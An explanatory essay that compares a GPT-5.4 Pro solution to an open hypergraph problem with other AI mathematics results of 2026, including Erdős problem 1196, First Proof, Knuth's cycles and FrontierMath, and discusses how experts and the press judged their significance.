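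The age of the problems also mattered. Headlines about Erdős problems give their age as 60 or 80 years, while the question about H(n) dates only from 2019. Problem 1196 was also easier to introduce, because it concerns relatives of the prime numbers, which most people remember from school. The radio programme More or Less gave the example of 4, 5 and 6, none of which divides another, and told listeners that everything else was "way too complicated". A reporter covering H(n) would first have had to explain what a hypergraph is.

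The experts also had a better story to tell. Scientific American explained its interest by saying that prominent mathematicians had tried the problem and that the model had used a method new to problems of this kind. Nature also singled out a strategy that "surprised specialists". Brian, who had set the hypergraph problem, commented warmly on the proof but admitted that he had wondered about the same approach before. His comment appeared on the website of the organisation announcing the result. A journalist seeking an independent expert that week would have had about ten people to choose from.

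## How observers ranked it among the AI mathematics of early 2026

Hardly anyone compared the hypergraph result in print with other AI mathematics, and it seems no mathematician did. Brian rated the problem at the lowest of four levels, but only relative to others on Epoch's list.

Two of the small websites that reported the result compared it with other AI work in mathematics. gentic.news chose FunSearch, a Google system that had found better algorithms for packing items into bins and for the cap set problem in combinatorics. Its writer thought a solution from a general-purpose language model would be "a significant first", although people had already used such models to solve several open problems. AI Beat linked the result to Barreto and Price's work on Erdős problems but didn't rank one above the other.

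In May, Castelvecchi (2026) surveyed AI mathematics for Nature in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* The article mentions Erdős problems that Price and Barreto solved together, but not the hypergraph result. Physics World also left the result out of its article on the subject later that month. These omissions don't show that either reporter thought the result minor, since either may not have known about it.

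A fuller ranking has to rest on separate comments, most of them by people who were judging a single result.

### The Erdős problems of the winter

In autumn 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. According to heise online, Tao and Bloom soon clarified that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. In January 2026, users of GPT-5.2 obtained proofs of problems 281 and 728. The proof of 728, obtained by Barreto and Price, resembled earlier work.

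Tao, who keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, at first considered the proof of Problem 281 perhaps the clearest AI solution to date. Then a commenter noticed that the result followed from older theorems, and the entry was moved to a different section.

Human effort varied a lot between results. Price wrote on the Erdős problems forum that problem 851 had taken more than 20 follow-up prompts and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's time. GPT-5.4 Pro solved Epoch's hypergraph task in its first reply.

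Experts were unimpressed by most of these results. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and forgotten until Bloom's website popularised them, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Litt told Castelvecchi that problem 1196 was "reasonably interesting", unlike the Erdős problems AI had solved in the preceding months. His comparison doesn't include the hypergraph problem, which Erdős never posed.

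The hypergraph problem was no better known than the winter's Erdős problems, but the people who posed it had tried repeatedly to solve it, and nobody has found an older solution. On that evidence, it ranks above most of the Erdős problems, though no expert has said so.

### First Proof

On 5 February 2026, 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a test of ten questions from their own research. They had answered the questions but not published the answers, so a model could not look them up. Anyone could submit AI solutions for about a week.

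OpenAI submitted an attempt at each of the ten questions, and estimates in *First Proof submissions* that at least five are probably correct. It initially thought its answer to the second question was also correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. OpenAI thought a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week.

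Scientific American called the results mixed, since no model came close to solving all ten problems, and said it was too early to tell how many the models had solved without human help. According to Nature, the organisers did not officially verify the February results and had no independent way to rule out human help. In May, Castelvecchi reported that the status of some solutions was still unclear.

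The organisers ran the second round themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty expert referees judged 39 submissions from four AI systems, and that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Scientific American put the best model's score at six or seven.

First Proof is hard to compare with the hypergraph result. Its ten questions came from different fields, so they test a model's range better than one problem does. But somebody already knew the answer to each question, and the proofs were short, while the hypergraph problem was unsolved. There was also much less doubt about whether the hypergraph solution was correct and how much the users had contributed to it.

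### Knuth's cycles

At the end of February, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem had come up while he was writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*.

The problem concerns m³ points, each with three integer coordinates from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, one for each coordinate, and lead to the points where that coordinate is 1 higher, with m − 1 wrapping round to 0. The task is to show that, for every m above 2, the arrows can be divided into three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once.

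In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) describes how Claude found the solution. Knuth had solved the case m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found examples up to m = 16 by computer. Stappers then gave Claude the problem in Knuth's words. In about an hour, Claude went through 31 recorded explorations, including simple formulas, exhaustive searches and random searches. After the 25th, it concluded that searching would not produce a general construction. In the 30th, it returned to an example from a random search and noticed that each choice in it depended on a single coordinate within each layer of points. This led to a program that worked for odd m.

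The help Knuth describes was mostly practical. Stappers restarted Claude when it stopped on errors and kept reminding it to write down its progress. He tested the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof. Knuth also worked out that there are exactly 760 solutions of the same general form, including the one Claude found.

Claude got stuck on even m. Another friend of Knuth's, Ho Boon Suan, got a program for even m of at least 8 from GPT-5.3-Codex, then asked the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that it worked. The model wrote a 14-page paper that Ho did not have to edit and that Knuth called "apparently flawless". Two months later, Castelvecchi still put the limit for proofs by current models at three or four pages.

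Knuth began his note with "Shock! Shock!" and celebrated a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". Brian more mildly called the hypergraph solution exciting, but his comment was mostly about the mathematics, whereas Knuth was also describing how he had changed his mind about generative AI.

Of all the results of that winter and spring, this one is the most like the hypergraph result. Each problem asked for a construction that works at infinitely many sizes, a program could check individual cases, and the person who posed the question judged the answer. But the hypergraph problem had been open for almost seven years rather than a few weeks, and GPT-5.4 Pro supplied its own proof. The hypergraph result is arguably more important mathematically, and Knuth's name very likely explains the difference in fame.

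### GPT-5.4's record and Naskręcki's problem

In early March, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50 per cent on Tiers 1–3 of the older FrontierMath benchmark and 38 per cent (18 of 48 problems) on Tier 4, the hardest. GPT-5.2 Pro held the previous Tier 4 record of 15 problems, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

These percentages come from an old version of the benchmark. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a revision that, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems, so later scores are not directly comparable.

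GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the open problems in the same round of tests. Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem* concluded that "the next frontier is still intact" and that models had not yet reached unsolved problems. The hypergraph solution overturned that conclusion before the end of March.

The 20-year problem in that headline was a Tier 4 problem by Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. Epoch AI had run the standard version of GPT-5.4 ten extra times on Tier 4, and the model solved the problem in one of those runs. NDTV's *Deeply Impressed* reports one success in 11 attempts and says the problem took nearly 20 years to design.

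Naskręcki found the solution "very nice, clean" and almost human. In a post quoted by NDTV, he described "an eerie feeling" and added, "My singularity has just happened". No comment on the hypergraph result is nearly as strong, even though Naskręcki, unlike Brian, already knew the answer to his problem. Naskręcki was impressed that a model could follow an idea he had thought about for decades.

An open problem is not necessarily harder for a model than a solved one. In Epoch's repeat runs, the same version of GPT-5.4 solved the hypergraph problem in two of four attempts, compared with one in 11 on Naskręcki's problem. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

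### The mathematics of problem 1196

Price used GPT-5.4 Pro again in April to solve Erdős problem 1196. Experts ranked this proof well above the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, mainly because of its method.

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if no member divides another. Its Erdős sum is the total of 1/(a ln a) over all members a. In 1966, Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, the sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Lichtman had proved the best bound before April, about 1.399.

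The new proof uses a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. The version in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) starts at a number n and repeatedly divides by a prime power. If a power of the prime p divides n, the chance of dividing by that power is ln p / ln n.

From 12, for example, the process can divide by 2, 4 or 3:

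- It moves to 6 with probability ln 2 / ln 12, or about 28 per cent.
- It moves to 3 with the same probability.
- It moves to 4 with probability ln 3 / ln 12, or about 44 per cent.

These probabilities add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, so the logarithms of the prime factors add up to ln 12. The same is true for every n.

Each number in such a sequence divides all the numbers before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The probabilities of hitting each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. When the process runs in reverse, from 1 upwards, it hits a large number n with a probability very close to 1/(n ln n), which is what n contributes to the Erdős sum. So if all the members are large, the proof shows that the sum can exceed 1 only slightly, by at most a constant divided by ln x.

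Tao (2026) explains in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, a blog post about the paper, that earlier authors had in effect used a different process, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so goes from 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. This favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small, and the basic version of the argument gives a bound of only about 1.78. Choosing the prime factor at random removes that bias.

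### Why experts ranked it higher

Tao calls the conjecture one of the best-known open problems about primitive sets. Lichtman's bound of 1.399 also made progress easy to measure, since anyone in the field could see what lowering it to 1 meant. The hypergraph proof closed a gap of similar size, about 39 per cent, but only around ten people knew the gap existed.

Alexeev and colleagues also used the method to prove problem 1217, another conjecture from 1966, and a corrected form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which they describe as a unifying "master theorem" for the area. It gave them a shorter proof of the theorem about primitive sets in Lichtman's doctoral thesis as well. Their paper appeared within a month of the AI's proof. The hypergraph construction has not yet led to anything comparable, and it does not carry over to the question about ideals that inspired it.

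The Decoder reported that when the proof appeared, Tao wrote that the link between whole numbers and Markov chains would be a "meaningful contribution" going well beyond this one problem. But he told Scientific American that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" and that the problem was perhaps easier than expected.

On the discussion page of Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao suggested that the proof might reflect survivor bias, because people were trying thousands of model runs on Erdős problems and reporting mostly the successes. He asked for repeat runs without internet access. Arb Research, a consultancy, shared ten with him, and eight produced a claimed proof, which made luck a less likely explanation but also made the problem look easier. Tao concluded that there were several natural ways to solve the problem and that the literature had settled on a less suitable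 approach.

Some of the warmest comments came from people with a stake in the proof. Lichtman, who according to Physics World called it a "Book Proof", meaning one of ideal elegance, became a coauthor of the paper, as did Tao. Another coauthor, Boris Alexeev, lists OpenAI as his affiliation. Litt was not an author, so his "reasonably interesting" is probably the best indication of how the result looked to outsiders. Brian rated the hypergraph problem in similar words.

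The two proofs are more alike than their reception suggests. Alexeev and colleagues say their approach generalises Lubell's 1966 argument about families of sets, and in most of Arb's runs the approach was called the "Lubell method". The hypergraph frames use the same kind of weights. In each case, GPT-5.4 Pro applied a standard tool of combinatorics where specialists had not. But Brian and Larson had already used similar weights, whereas nobody working on primitive sets had explicitly used a Markov chain like this one.

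### Fame, originality and documentation

No observer rated these results side by side. The placements in the table are inferences from the separate comments and records.

| Result | Fame of the question | Originality of the method | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems 281 and 728 | Low | Low, close to earlier work | Public discussion, but few records of failures |
| First Proof, February | Low, questions new to the public | No overall rating | Weak, human help unclear |
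| Knuth's cycles | Moderate, because of Knuth | Moderate | Strong, with a log of the search |
| Naskręcki's problem | Low | Praised by its author, but the answer was known | Success rate known |
| Hypergraph problem | Low | Moderate, a new combination of known tools | Strong |
| Erdős problem 1196 | High within its field | High | Strong |

The hypergraph result is the best documented, with a public transcript, a Lean proof and repeat runs on other models. Epoch had also published the problem and its rating beforehand, which nobody had done for problem 1196.

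The record for problem 1196 is better in other ways. The paper states which theorems came from autonomous runs and where people contributed ideas. The running times of Arb's repeat runs are public, and nine of the ten took between about 38 and 67 minutes. A summary of GPT-5.4 Pro's reasoning is also available, which Tao called "quite a chaotic internal thought process". It doesn't show where the main idea came from, and the function that determines the probabilities never appears in it. The log in Knuth's note shows most clearly how a model reached its answer.

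The hypergraph result belongs in the middle of the early 2026 AI results for originality. It settled a conjecture, which is more than a routine adaptation usually achieves, but it did not give specialists a new way of thinking about a whole area.

### Whether rating the problem in advance helped

Epoch AI expected in January that rating problems in advance would make AI solutions easier to put in context than the Erdős solutions had been. The hypergraph problem's ratings gave a fairly good idea of how hard people had tried to solve it, but with Erdős problem 281, people learned only after the announcement that older theorems were enough.

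The ratings were a less reliable guide to significance. Most early reports left out Brian's rating, and Epoch later decided the problem was too minor for the benchmark. Problem 1196 had no rating, but its significance was much easier to judge because specialists had published partial results and could say within days what was new. One contributor's estimate is a poor substitute for that, though it may be the only guide available for an obscure problem.

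The requirement that a program be able to check the answer also excluded problems like 1196, which requires a proof about all primitive sets and so has no single object for a program to test. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems are of this kind. Their own benchmark of Erdős problems, which Epoch released later in the year, requires a proof in Lean instead. Bloom still chose the problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, which was the better part of Epoch's original idea.

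### The view from December 2026

By December 2026, the hypergraph result looked like a small, early example of what had become common. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about points in the plane, and Adamczewski and Bloom count this among the solutions that marked a "watershed moment". In September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. In October, the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average computing time at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. AI help had also become ordinary in research on hypergraph Ramsey numbers. *Hypergraph Ramsey Numbers via Oriented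 Palette Constructions* (2026) mentions in a short declaration that its first proof was obtained with input from ChatGPT-6, and that the mathematicians then found a simpler one themselves. The March hypergraph result is still well documented by comparison, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs.
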